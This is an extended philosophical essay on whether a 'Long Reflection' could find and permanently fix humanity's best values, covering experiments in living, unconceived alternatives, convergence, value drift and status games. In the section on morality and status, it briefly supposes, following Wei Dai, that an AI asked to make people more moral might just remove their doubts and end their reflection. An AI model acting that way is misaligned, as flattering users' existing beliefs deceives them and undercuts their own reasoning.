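Mill (1859) argued in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty*, that there should be "different experiments of living" while human beings are imperfect. He thought people should test the worth of each way of life by trying it, as long as they do not injure others.

Elizabeth Anderson's 1991 article *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* treats Mill's life as such an experiment. His father raised him on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ in amount but that none is higher in kind. At twenty Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he worked for came about at once, realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover. On Anderson's reading, Bentham's theory failed the test because it could neither explain the crisis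 nor offer a remedy. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes her criterion that a conception of the good should give a person a self-understanding she finds compelling, one that can explain and resolve her predicament.

If Anderson is right, experience can count against a theory of value, which gives premise 2 some support. But Mill's case is weak evidence on its own. Depressions often lift without any change of philosophy, and we cannot compare Mill with a version of himself raised on poetry. The criterion is also rather easy to meet, since a false religion can give a convert a compelling account of why he was miserable and why he no longer is.

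Larger experiments have had other problems. Schliesser describes New Lanark, the Scottish mill village where Robert Owen housed and educated his workers, raised the age at which children started work, and made a great deal of money. Owen presented the village as an experimental test of his principles and declared them valid for all times and people, but he published no protocols or data. He also taught his principles to the villagers from early childhood, so their agreement with him was partly a product of the experiment. Anyone raising a generation under a new value would find this hard to avoid, because children have to learn some values.

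In later work, Anderson looks for safeguards in how an experiment is run. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) proposes evaluating the process behind a moral change, so that people can recognise progress without assuming their preferred answer. A change is more likely to be an improvement if it came from reducing bias or from an experiment in living. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) applies this approach to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery. All three tried out systems of free labour, and freed people's disputes over the terms of that labour strongly influenced what people came to understand by freedom. Anderson argues that experiments correct moral bias better when everyone affected can help to design and interpret them.

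Experience without such challenges can teach very little. John Newton, a devout Christian, worked in the slave trade without moral scruples. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, an account of one of Anderson's lectures, he looked back on this work with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. He had lived by the trade's values for years without learning what was wrong with it, though the enslaved people he transported could have told him.

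Testing values this way would take a great many societies. If MacAskill's 10 billion people were divided into societies of a million, there would be 10,000 societies at a time. Each trial might need a century, so that people who had grown up under a value could live with it into old age. In 10,000 years there could then be a million trials, enough to try every mixture of six concerns once, with each concern weighted on a ten-step scale. But a society can fail because of a drought or a bad leader, so each mixture would need repeating. With ten trials per mixture, the surveyors could cover mixtures of only five concerns. They could concentrate on the promising candidates, but they would have to pick those from descriptions.

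The trials would also affect one another. People would move to societies that seemed to be doing well, or copy them at home, and parents would pass on what they had learned. This is cultural evolution, which a freeze is meant to end. Closing the borders would stop the copying, but it would also stop people in one society from reporting to those in another. With the borders open, values might spread because they made a society rich or exciting to visit, even if they didn't make it good to live in. By the last round, the trials would have shaped everyone who was judging them.

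### Values nobody can yet consider

All these trials would be limited to ways of life that humans can lead. In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that some of the best ways of life may be beyond human reach. Just as chimpanzees cannot enjoy philosophy or grasp what it is like to be human, people may be unable to appreciate what beings with much longer lives, better minds or new senses could value.

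Bostrom thinks such values could already be ours. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, a person could already have values that she cannot recognise, because she lacks the faculties to become fully acquainted with them.

Nobody can give an example of a value beyond human understanding, so Bostrom's claim has to rest on analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since a chimpanzee could understand little of what humans care about. If he is right, surveyors could complete the survey only by altering themselves, which would be a transformative experience in Paul's full sense. The altered surveyors might report that their new values were far superior, but the unaltered ones could not tell whether the others had discovered better values or had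 only come to prefer different ones.

Some alternatives are within human reach, but nobody has thought of them yet. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly missed alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, supposed that parents' organs shed tiny particles that built the same organs in their children. According to Stanford, he never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because the same inherited material had produced both. This matters because scientists often accept a theory when it beats every rival they can think of, which is a good method only if the true theory is among the candidates.

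A similar argument about ethics is that moral thinkers have often missed good alternatives, so today's thinkers are probably missing some too. The historical support for this is less clear than it may seem. Aristotle had heard the case against slavery and rejected it. If most of the great moral errors are like this, a wider search would not have prevented them, and the problem is how people judge the values they already know about. One better example of a overlooked moral question is whether a larger but less happy population could be better than a smaller and happier one, which few people, if any, asked before Henry Sidgwick did in 1874.

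Ethics also has no clear equivalent of the later success that shows a new scientific theory was worth having. A new theory of heredity can correctly predict the results of crosses that an old one gets wrong, but when a new moral theory displaces an old one, the reason may just be that the people judging them have changed. So nobody can compile a list of missed moral theories as securely as Stanford compiled his list of missed scientific ones. A missed theory also need not overturn every verdict, since any theory of ethics worth considering would condemn torturing people for fun. Unconceived alternatives are more of a threat to claims about what matters most or how to trade one good against another, and a final choice of values would depend on such claims.

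Stanford's critics reply that modern science has more people and better methods, so it should miss fewer alternatives. Stanford has answered that funding and peer review make it more conservative. A Long Reflection might also miss fewer, because it would have far more thinkers than ancient Athens. But after several thousand years of reading one another, they might all be considering much the same alternatives.

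Even a complete survey of values might not stay complete. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, argues that people have limited minds and start life without a full picture of what the world could contain, so they keep meeting situations in which they have no settled view of what would be good or bad. To form one, Ammann argues, they must change their values, if only by adding to them or making them more precise. For example, contraception raised new questions about sex and marriage, and artificial wombs might do the same for parenthood.

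One objection is that people already held the relevant values in a latent form, and the new situation only brought them out. Ammann replies that a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. If either could happen, the early value did not determine the later one. Another objection is that only shallow values change, while deeper ones stay fixed. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when she learns it is empty, but she still likes chocolate. Ammann answers that any change can be explained this way by inventing a deep enough value, such as pleasure, so the explanation predicts nothing.

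Ammann makes a good case that human values are not all settled in advance. The argument is weaker against a survey of general principles. A utilitarian who had never heard of artificial wombs would still know how to assess them, by asking whether they made people happier. But few people hold a principle that covers everything, and the surveyors could not assume that the winning values would include one. Most values are more like honesty, in that people have to work out again what it requires when they meet a new way of misleading someone.

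### The danger of looking

The arguments so far support looking widely, listening to people who have lived differently, and staying open to new ideas. Openness is risky, though, because an idea can spread by being persuasive without being right. Christianity and Islam have each won more than a billion followers, and they contradict each other about whether Jesus was divine, so at least one has spread that far while being wrong about a central question. Conquest and state power explain only part of this success. In future, people might also use AI to design ideas to be as persuasive as possible.

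The worst case is a trap, a bad set of values that most people who seriously consider it will adopt permanently. One way to keep people committed is to forbid them to consider other values. Few believers obey such a rule perfectly today, but thought-control technology might force them to.

Suppose surveyors examine candidates in random order, and one in a thousand is excellent and one in a thousand is a trap. Even if they can recognise an excellent candidate on sight and stop there, they have only an even chance of reaching one before a trap catches them. More time does not improve those odds, because they depend on the ratio of excellent candidates to traps. If the surveyors examine 10,000 candidates before choosing, their chance of escaping every trap is 0.999 to the ten-thousandth power, or about 0.005 per cent.

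These figures are invented, and a real population would not succumb all at once, but they show that a remedy has to remove a larger share of the traps than of the excellent candidates. A screen that removed nine tenths of the traps and half of the excellent candidates would raise the surveyors' chance from a half to five sixths. A screen that blocked ideas for being persuasive might remove both kinds at the same rate and leave the chance at a half, since good values are often persuasive too.

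One proposed remedy is to have an AI system simulate people considering an idea and check whether sound reasoning or some quirk of the brain convinced them. This would require an account of what counts as a good reason to change one's values, which is a large part of what the Long Reflection is meant to find out. A simpler proposal is to consider only values that require their holders to keep listening to others. This would exclude the crudest traps, but not a value that encouraged open-mindedness while making every other view seem dull. It might also exclude a good value that involved firm commitment.

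Cryptographers can already prove that a mathematical statement is true without revealing anything else, using what is called a zero-knowledge proof. A similar proof might let someone show that a set of values has some desirable property without exposing anyone to the values themselves. But people would first have to agree on the property and state it precisely, and a really new value might be good for reasons nobody had thought of.

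Humanity could also divide into many separate communities, each reflecting in its own way, so that they didn't all fall into the same trap. If a tenth of them reached good values, they might trade with the rest and still get much of what they wanted. That depends on the others being willing to trade, and a community that believed it should convert or conquer its neighbours might refuse.

Another proposal is to ask how easily people could give up a value once they had adopted it, and to treat the value as suspect if they could not. This may be easier to measure than whether the value is good. But a mother's love for her child would fail the test, and so would the convictions of an abolitionist whom no argument could persuade to accept slavery again.

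## Whether long reflection would settle on a best set of values

Even if the surveyors have escaped the traps, know of every candidate that matters and can compare any two of them, they might still disagree about which set of values is best. After ten thousand years of study, one group might rank knowledge above happiness while another does the reverse, with neither able to find a mistake in the other's reasoning. Premise 3 is that reflection would instead single out one set of values as the best.

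### What "best" would mean

Moral realists believe that some facts about value hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, the best set of values is the correct one, and reflection is a way of looking for it. In that case, people could be wrong even if they all agreed after a million years of reflection.

Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, but they can still worry about getting their values wrong. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that where realists speak of the correct moral view, anti-realists can usually speak of their idealised values, the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Each person has their own idealised values, so humanity has a single best set only if everyone's turn out to be the same.

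A realist treats agreement as evidence of which values are best, and that evidence is only as good as the process that produced the agreement. For an anti-realist, agreement after ideal reflection would settle the question, because there is no further fact about which values are best. If people still disagreed at the end, a realist could say that at most one side was correct, though perhaps nobody would know which. An anti-realist would have to say there was no single best set of values for a freeze to preserve.

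### Agreement in the past

MacAskill once said in an interview, quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, that if there is a correct moral view, he "would hope" that extremely well-informed people with vast amounts of time, and perhaps enhanced minds, would converge on it.

One reason for this hope is that many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Better evidence could lead them to agree. Other disputes rest on errors of reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out.

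Some philosophers also draw on history to argue that reflection would bring people to agree. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that people had already settled many moral disputes that once looked hopeless, partly by arguing about them, so fully rational people would probably settle the rest. He thought the best explanation for this progress was that argument leads people towards moral truths. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, finds similar reasoning in other philosophers, including Michael Huemer and David Brink. Huemer points out that opinion has turned against slavery, torture and colonialism almost everywhere, and says that slavery ended because it was unjust. Brink says that when people change their minds about such practices after informed reflection, they nearly always move from approval to disapproval.

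Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have grown more alike, but replies that the causes could have been "arational", meaning unrelated to truth. Some such causes operate within argument itself, since audiences respond to eloquence and good looks, and people dislike standing out. In an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. Their judgements of its movement differed widely at first, but converged once they had to share them with the group.

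Other causes of agreement don't depend on argument. From the seventh century, non-Muslims under Islamic rule had to pay a special tax for legal protection, which gave them a financial reason to convert, and the converts' descendants grew up with the new norms. In the tenth century, Danish rulers had a military reason to become Christian, because it helped them stay independent of the Germans. People may also value agreement for its own sake, just as football teammates need to wear the same colour, though it hardly matters which colour they wear.

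Huemer answers that separate local causes like these would not push so many countries in the same direction. Hassan responds with Nietzsche's account of European morality, in which the weak promoted equality and compassion to protect themselves from the strong. If equality makes most people safer, belief in it could keep spreading into new areas of life even if it isn't true.

Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the realist's argument, but an argument to the best explanation can survive the existence of worse ones. Nietzsche's story also fits animal welfare badly, because protecting pigs does nothing for the safety of the people who vote for it. Still, Hassan is right that realists need historical evidence about why people came to agree, and participants in a Long Reflection would need similar evidence about themselves. They could get some by splitting into communities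 that reflect in isolation for a thousand years. Sherif's subjects converged only after they had heard one another, so if the isolated communities reached the same values, fear of standing out could not explain their agreement, although a shared biology still might.

### Why Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to diverge

By 2025 MacAskill had come to doubt that long reflection would settle on a best set of values. He and Moorhouse ask whether there will be widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about, whatever it turns out to be. Even a woman who helps the poor because she cares about them lacks this motivation if she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more. Many readers of their drafts thought that even a world dictator would, under good conditions,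 work out what was valuable and pursue it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think present agreement is weak evidence that long reflection would settle on a best set of values. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences can both support a new hospital. But with much more advanced technology, the first might want to turn people into beings in permanent, featureless bliss, who would have hardly any preferences to satisfy. Agreement can also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

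People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so those whose views are close now could end up far apart. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. They also model reflection as a random walk, in which each person's views take a series of steps in random directions. The typical distance between two people then grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps each, they would be about 141 steps apart.

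This result depends on nothing pulling people together. Suppose that each step also closes 1 per cent of the distance to some common point. Two people would then typically be only about 10 steps apart, however long they went on. The random walk therefore illustrates divergence but gives no reason to expect it, because the dispute is about whether such a pull exists. One reader of the summary suggested that a minority who really care about finding the good could create this pull by slowly influencing everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that bad views might spread better than good ones, even among people who reason very well, in which case people would be drawn towards the wrong common point.

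They find the evidence of past moral progress weak for several reasons. People today got their values from the same history they are judging, so they would naturally think it moved in the right direction. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that would have gone differently if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Or they may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they might lose their advantage once machines do the work.

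How much progress there has been is also open to question. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would have over a billion people. A total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the total happiness of everyone, might therefore count the move to small families as an enormous loss. Few people would agree, but the example shows how much judgments of history depend on the values of the person judging.

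Even if the progress was real, it happened mainly because women and enslaved people protested, went on strike and argued for their own freedom, and this may not work for the questions that remain. Chickens cannot argue for themselves, and neither can people who will never exist unless somebody decides to create them. Engineers might also design digital minds that never complain about their treatment.

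MacAskill and Moorhouse also make a more general argument that applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the correct ethics is probably very strange to us. People might resist learning it, and those who did learn it might feel little desire to act on it. If there are no moral facts, nothing guarantees that people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways will reach the same values. Ethics has many "free parameters", meaning choices that a general theory leaves open. For example, two people who agree that only pleasure matters still have to decide which experience is best, and a civilisation that could produce any experience would need an answer.

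Even if two groups are likely to agree on each open question, they are unlikely to agree on all of them, because there are so many. If they have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they have only a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all 20. The answers would probably not be independent, since groups that agree about animals may well agree about digital minds too. Some disagreements would also matter very little. But if each group thinks the other's favourite experience is nearly worthless, a single disagreement could leave one of them with almost nothing it values.

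The argument seems stronger on the anti-realist side. Physicists have accepted very strange theories, so strangeness alone does not stop people from agreeing, although physicists had experiments to persuade them. The worry about motivation also matters less for a Long Reflection than for the future in general, because people who devote ten thousand years to finding the best values presumably intend to act on them, though their descendants may not. MacAskill's best guess is that a surviving humanity will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could, and he puts more hope in compromise between groups that never agree than in convergence.

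Even if moral realism is true, there might be no single best set of values. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that ways of life can each be good in themselves and yet exclude one another. Athens gave its citizens a broad say in politics and considerable personal freedom, while Sparta had discipline and compulsory service, and no city could have had all of these. If Berlin is right, perfectly informed people could agree about everything good in both cities and still have no reason to rank one first. The surveyors would then have to choose between them more or less arbitrarily, and freezing the result would permanently rule out an equally good alternative.

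### Which reflection counts

For an anti-realist, the answer depends on what ideal reflection is, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in *On the limits of idealized values*. Treating people's idealised values as the standard explains some mistakes very well. For example, if Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot that feels nothing, he would stop wanting this once he knew.

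Alfred's mistake is easy to correct because what he wants stays the same. In other cases, the procedure has to turn conflicting feelings and principles into a consistent set of values, and different procedures may do this differently. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her ideal reflection includes reading everything, she will end up as an egoist and be glad of it. If it leaves out books that work like brainwashing, she will remain an altruist. She can't determine from the book's factual content which version is ideal.

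Under one test, a method of persuasion fails if it would have worked for any message. A hypnotist who could make people believe anything would fail. But a person's love for her home town would fail too, since she would have loved another town if she had grown up there. And a novel that could persuade people only of egoism might pass.

Giving people complete information does not solve the problem. Carlsmith points out that someone who had it would need a mind far larger than any human's, and he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enlarged self recommends a universe of intricate machines that bounce light around. The machines aren't conscious, and the enlarged self can explain their appeal only by a vague comparison with abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but his enlarged self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.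 Carlsmith cannot tell whether his enlarged self has discovered something or merely changed his tastes, and unaltered surveyors would have the same difficulty with their altered colleagues.

Carlsmith considers choosing the procedure independently of the person's attitudes, based on her present attitudes, or based on her idealised ones, and finds problems with all three. Her present attitudes may conflict or may not address the matter. Using her idealised attitudes would be circular, because nobody knows what they are until some procedure has produced them. He concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give each imagined version of themselves, and that they partly create their values by doing so.

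A person's values are under-defined if all the facts about her beliefs and psychology are consistent with more than one set of values. This need not matter if every such set leads to the same decisions. But it does matter if she has to choose between, say, creating many new happy people and making existing people happier, and her psychology supports both answers. Repeating the same reflection might then give a different result.

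Someone who starts with an open mind also has to form convictions at some point or she will never finish, and there is no neutral rule for when to do so. She may miss a better idea if she commits early, but if she waits, she may drift towards whatever she happens to be reading when she finally gives up. A realist could say that she should commit when she can see the truth, but an anti-realist can't.

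### Two arguments in a different order

Suppose Ruth is unsure whether she should care equally about everyone. One argument is that distance cannot affect how much a child's life matters, and that her stronger feelings for people close to her are an evolutionary bias. Another is that loving particular people is one of the surest signs of what matters, and that theories which conflict with it are probably wrong. She finds the arguments equally good.

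If Ruth hears the argument for impartiality first, she comes to distrust her feelings of closeness, so the argument from love, which relies on those feelings, persuades her less. If she hears the argument from love first, she comes to trust such feelings more than abstract principles, so the argument for impartiality persuades her less. Neither version of Ruth has made an obvious mistake. Each judges the second argument using what she learned from the first.

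Invented numbers can illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose Ruth starts with even odds on impartiality. An argument at full strength multiplies or divides those odds by 4, but an argument against the view she currently favours changes them only by a factor of 2. If she hears the case for impartiality first, her odds rise from 1 to 4 and then fall to 2, so she ends at two to one in favour. If she hears the case against it first, they fall to 1/4 and then rise to 1/2, so she ends at two to one against.

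Hearing more arguments would not necessarily bring the two versions of Ruth together. Suppose both hear the same ten further arguments, which alternate between the sides, starting with one for impartiality. By the same rule, one Ruth ends at 64 to 1 in favour and the other at 64 to 1 against. The longer reflection has made each version more confident and widened the gap between them.

If Ruth gave every argument its full strength, she would end at even odds whatever the order, but she would have to ignore what each argument implies about the other. She could also run her reflection in every possible order, perhaps by simulation, and average the results, but in this example the results from the two starting orders cancel out. Neither method gives her a verdict, and a civilisation that needed one would have to let some accident decide it, perhaps which philosopher was born first.

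### Whether the pause would distort the result

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a society carrying out a Long Reflection would be a bad one.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, starts from the premise that irreversible change is common. People's small choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. No one planned for whole cities to depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding them would now take generations. Preventing nuclear war or a pandemic means controlling a few dangerous activities, but preventing ordinary irreversible change for centuries would require controlling much of everyday life. Hanson thinks this would take coordination strong enough to be called "world government".

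Hanson also expects such a government to change what people value. People would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it proper or even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider important decisions, but he objects to stopping nearly all change for centuries.

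Ord partly answers the charge about world government. In *The Precipice* he guesses that humanity could achieve existential security with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. MichaelA's milder version of the Long Reflection also forbids only major irreversible mistakes. But irreversibility is a matter of degree. With enough money and cooperation, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, so defenders have to say how hard a change must be to reverse before they would forbid it. If they set the limit high, daily life could go on much as before, but gradual changes could still deprive the reflectors of the choice.

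Defenders can also point out that people lived in nearly static societies for most of human history. This makes a long pause seem more feasible, but also makes Hanson's fear of a permanent one more plausible.

The danger of a veto depends on how willing people remain to end the pause. Suppose 20 groups each hold a veto and vote once a century, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to end the pause. All 20 would agree in about 1.2 per cent of votes, giving a 69 per cent chance of ending the pause within 10,000 years. If people grew fond of the pause and each group's chance of agreeing fell to 50 per cent, the chance of ending it in that time would fall to about one in ten thousand. A fixed end date would avoid this, but it might arrive before the reflectors had an answer.

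Making it easy to leave has the opposite problem, which is that the pause might not hold. Stocker argues that the first group to settle the galaxy could gain enough to make breaking the pause worthwhile, and that if others expect this, they have a reason to move first. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold people back. His argument depends on how easily a group could leave unnoticed, and the launch of a fleet of starships would be hard to hide.

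Economic growth raises a similar difficulty. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *Liberalism Forever* that even 3 per cent growth a year would make the world economy more than 360 times larger after 200 years. Such growth would transform society, so a pause meant to prepare people for radical change would first have to prevent that change. Goldstein and Salib also ask what proponents of the Long Reflection want to add if it instead means the debate and revision that liberal societies already carry on.

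Goldstein and Salib also consider handing the reflection over to a superintelligent AI, which might do millions of years of thinking in an hour. This would avoid the long pause, but people would still have to decide what to do if they found the AI's answer repugnant. They could force everyone to obey it, which Goldstein and Salib reject as illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else, but then it might persuade hardly anyone.

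Strong central control might also leave the reflectors with fewer ideas. China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a time of great philosophical variety, flourished during the Warring States period. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) compares it with the Italian Renaissance, when relentless war also accompanied intellectual creativity, and suggests that different values coexist more easily without an empire. It also acknowledges that variety may have other sources. A peaceful federation could protect variety by law, but it would have to tolerate communities that rejected the reflection itself.

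### Thinking without practical tests

People may also think worse when nothing depends on their being right. A company that misjudges its customers loses money, and a general who ignores the terrain loses battles. In a Long Reflection with no wars and little growth, fewer mistakes would hurt the people who made them so quickly. Ideas could then spread because they were fun to believe, made people look good or could be used to shame doubters. If the economy stopped growing, one person could usually get richer only at someone else's expense, and people might use moral arguments to fight over who deserved what.

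One reply is that practical success tests beliefs about what works, not about what is good. Slave plantations, for example, made money for centuries. But practical work also trains people to follow an argument, notice evidence and admit mistakes, and these habits are useful in ethics. People in a long reflection could keep many of these habits by continuing to do science and engineering, which the usual proposals allow.

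MacAskill has suggested another practical test: letting people move freely between societies and seeing where they go. This would give some evidence about which societies are better to live in, but it can mislead. Suppose one society raises many children, and a neighbour that raises none attracts them as adults because life there is slightly easier. The neighbour would win on migration even though it could not survive without the first society. MacAskill's proposal also limits how powerful any one country can become. If that meant limiting population, the most popular societies would have to turn people away, and the test would stop working.

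A lack of emergencies could also affect the result. Many people become committed altruists because something happening now distresses them, such as a famine or the treatment of animals. Humanity would have dealt with the worst dangers before a Long Reflection began, and people who grew up in such comfort might never form that kind of commitment. They might judge more calmly or be less able to see why suffering matters so much.

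Stocker doubts that philosophers work better when isolated from events. Thucydides meant his history to be a possession for all time, but he could not have written it without living through the Peloponnesian War. Like Aristotle, reflectors would have a society of their own to defend. If they had reached the Long Reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, for instance, they might find it hard to conclude that this was a crime. Stocker also asks why they would ever want to finish the project if they enjoyed it.

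### Morality and status

These worries assume people would at least be trying to find the best values. Wei Dai thinks the vast majority do not care about finding them through careful philosophical reasoning, and are playing status games instead. On this view, people adopt and display moral beliefs largely to win respect from their own group. A man who wanted the approval of his church would look for arguments that supported its teaching, and with more time to reflect he would find more of them.

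Dai also worries about people who ask a helpful AI to make them more moral, and partly mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe. The AI could do as they asked and end their reflection. This is a serious problem for the Long Reflection, which depends on people staying curious for thousands of years. If nobody were poor and public life were mostly moral debate, moral reputation might also be the main kind of status left to compete for.

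One reply, which Dai accepts, is that philosophers play status games too, but in a group that admires good arguments and changes of mind. This suggests that a Long Reflection could work if enough people admired the right things, just as scientists have managed to give prestige for discoveries that prove their elders wrong. But a moral community that rewarded clever arguments, with no experiments to check them, might end up with clever arguments for false conclusions. AI advisers that helped everyone compete for status could also upset any balance such a community had reached.

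Another reply is that people's real values are largely innate, and status affects only what they claim to value. If so, status competition would corrupt the debate but not the values, and surveyors might be able to recover those values by studying people's private choices. Dai doubts this account. Its defenders would also have to explain why people have died for moral beliefs when they could have saved their lives by pretending to give them up.

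### Whether people would accept the answer

Even people who never changed their minds might accept the result of a process they thought fair. In 2022 Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 American online workers, who were not a nationally representative sample. Respondents disagreed sharply about particular issues. For example, about 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. Most of those who thought it acceptable said they would still think so if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. Over 80 per cent thought they were unlikely to change their moral beliefs within ten years.

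The researchers then asked what makes a good social policy and offered seven ways of arriving at one: democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned people who disagree. Respondents rated each under four conditions. One gave no setting, and another described a future society in which everyone was well-meaning, better educated than today's professors and much smarter than the smartest people now alive. In the other two, the same society reached the opposite of the respondent's view, either on moral questions in general or on abortion.

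Average agreement rose when respondents imagined the better society, fell when that society contradicted them, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Even on abortion, it stayed positive for every method except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular choice. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe take this as mild evidence that people would defer to idealised reflection even when it contradicted their own views.

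They also give reasons for caution. People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, and their answers about an imaginary society may not predict what they would do in a real one. Most respondents also expected every method to move towards their own opinions, and the more they expected this, the more they tended to approve of the method. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this probably does not explain all of the approval.

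The survey asked about social policy, which a later government can usually reverse. Someone who would tolerate an abortion law she thought wrong might still oppose making its underlying values permanent. Respondents also approved of several methods at once, and the survey did not ask which should prevail if a vote and a debate gave opposite answers.

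## Why values change, and what attempts to stop them show

Even if a Long Reflection ended with an answer that everyone accepted, each generation would have to learn the chosen values from the one before. A society that wanted to fix those values for good would have to pass them on hundreds or thousands of times without a serious error. How hard that would be depends on why values change.

### What a freeze has to prevent

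Evolution by selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass their differences on, and that some variants gain more successors than others. Both genes and values meet these conditions. Some parents are strict and others lenient, for example, and people often raise their children the way they were raised. If strict parents have larger families or attract more imitators, strictness becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it to.

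Even a slight advantage in passing on a value adds up over a Long Reflection. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a rival value, and these holders pass it on to 5 per cent more successors than other people have. The ratio of holders to others then grows by 5 per cent a generation and reaches one to one after ln 999/ln 1.05, or about 142, generations, which is roughly 3,500 years at 25 years each. For the first thousand years the holders would stay below 1 per cent of the population, so a government that tolerated harmless eccentrics might see no reason to act.

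Values can also change when no variant has an advantage. If every child copies an adult picked at random, some values will get more copies than others by luck, and these differences accumulate over generations. Biologists call this random drift. Value drift can result from either random drift or selection.

The strength of random drift depends on how many people serve as models. If two values each have half the population, chance typically moves the split by √(0.25/*N*) per generation, where *N* is the number of models. With 10 billion models, the movement would add up to about a tenth of a percentage point in a million years. If everyone instead learned from 100 schools, each teaching one value picked up from a random school of the previous generation, the split would typically move by 5 percentage points per generation, and one of the values would probably vanish within a few thousand years.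 Drift would therefore be stronger under a central school system with few teachers, even if the system were set up to freeze values.

A freeze could block these processes by suppressing variants, making copying perfect, or making every variant spread equally. Equal spread is the least useful because it would preserve any initial disagreements. It would also have to be exact, with one successor for each holder, because variants that spread equally only on average can still become more or less common by chance. Perfect copying would prevent new variants, but existing ones would still compete unless everyone began with the same values. Suppression can work even with imperfect teachers, but it would have to continue forever, because learners keep making mistakes and, as Ammann argues, new situations keep forcing people to extend their values.

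Mistakes in passing on a value do the most damage when they are mostly in the same direction. If pupils who half remember an austere rule usually remember it as milder than it was, austerity will fade even if no other value competes with it. By contrast, a value that people would reinvent for themselves, such as love for their own children, hardly needs to be protected from change.

### Copying the majority and the admired

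People are selective about whom they copy. Many conform, adopting the most common view more often than its share of the population alone would predict. They also copy prestigious people, even in matters that have nothing to do with why those people are admired.

Suppose a village prizes thrift, and each young person asks three adults and adopts the majority view. If 10 per cent of adults prefer display to thrift, the chance that at least two of the three prefer it is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. So 2.8 per cent of the next generation will favour display, and about 0.2 per cent of the one after that. Adopting the majority view corrects the lapses, so a group's values can be much more stable than any one person's memory of them, which would help anyone trying to stop values from changing.

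But suppose the village also has a few rich merchants who love display, and some young people copy them instead of asking around. If a tenth of each generation does this, support for display climbs to about 17 per cent and stays there. If 15 per cent do it, display gains a majority in the tenth generation, after about 250 years, and from then on conformity works against thrift. In this model, the tipping point is reached when exactly one in nine young people copy the merchants.

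Real villagers also think about what they copy, so we shouldn't expect to find that fraction in the real world. Still, the model shows how a society's values could seem fixed for centuries and then change because slightly more people had started to admire merchants with different values. A government that controlled the school curriculum but not who became famous would leave a major source of change in place.

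### How quickly values have changed

A population's values change when adults change their minds or when younger people with different views replace older ones. Someone planning to freeze values would want to know which matters more, so they could decide whether to watch the adults or the children.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions about attitudes and habits from the General Social Survey. The survey interviewed each participant, all American adults, three times over four years, with the full set of interviews running from 2006 to 2014. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they only waver around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

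One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The excess of 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, is the only evidence of lasting change.

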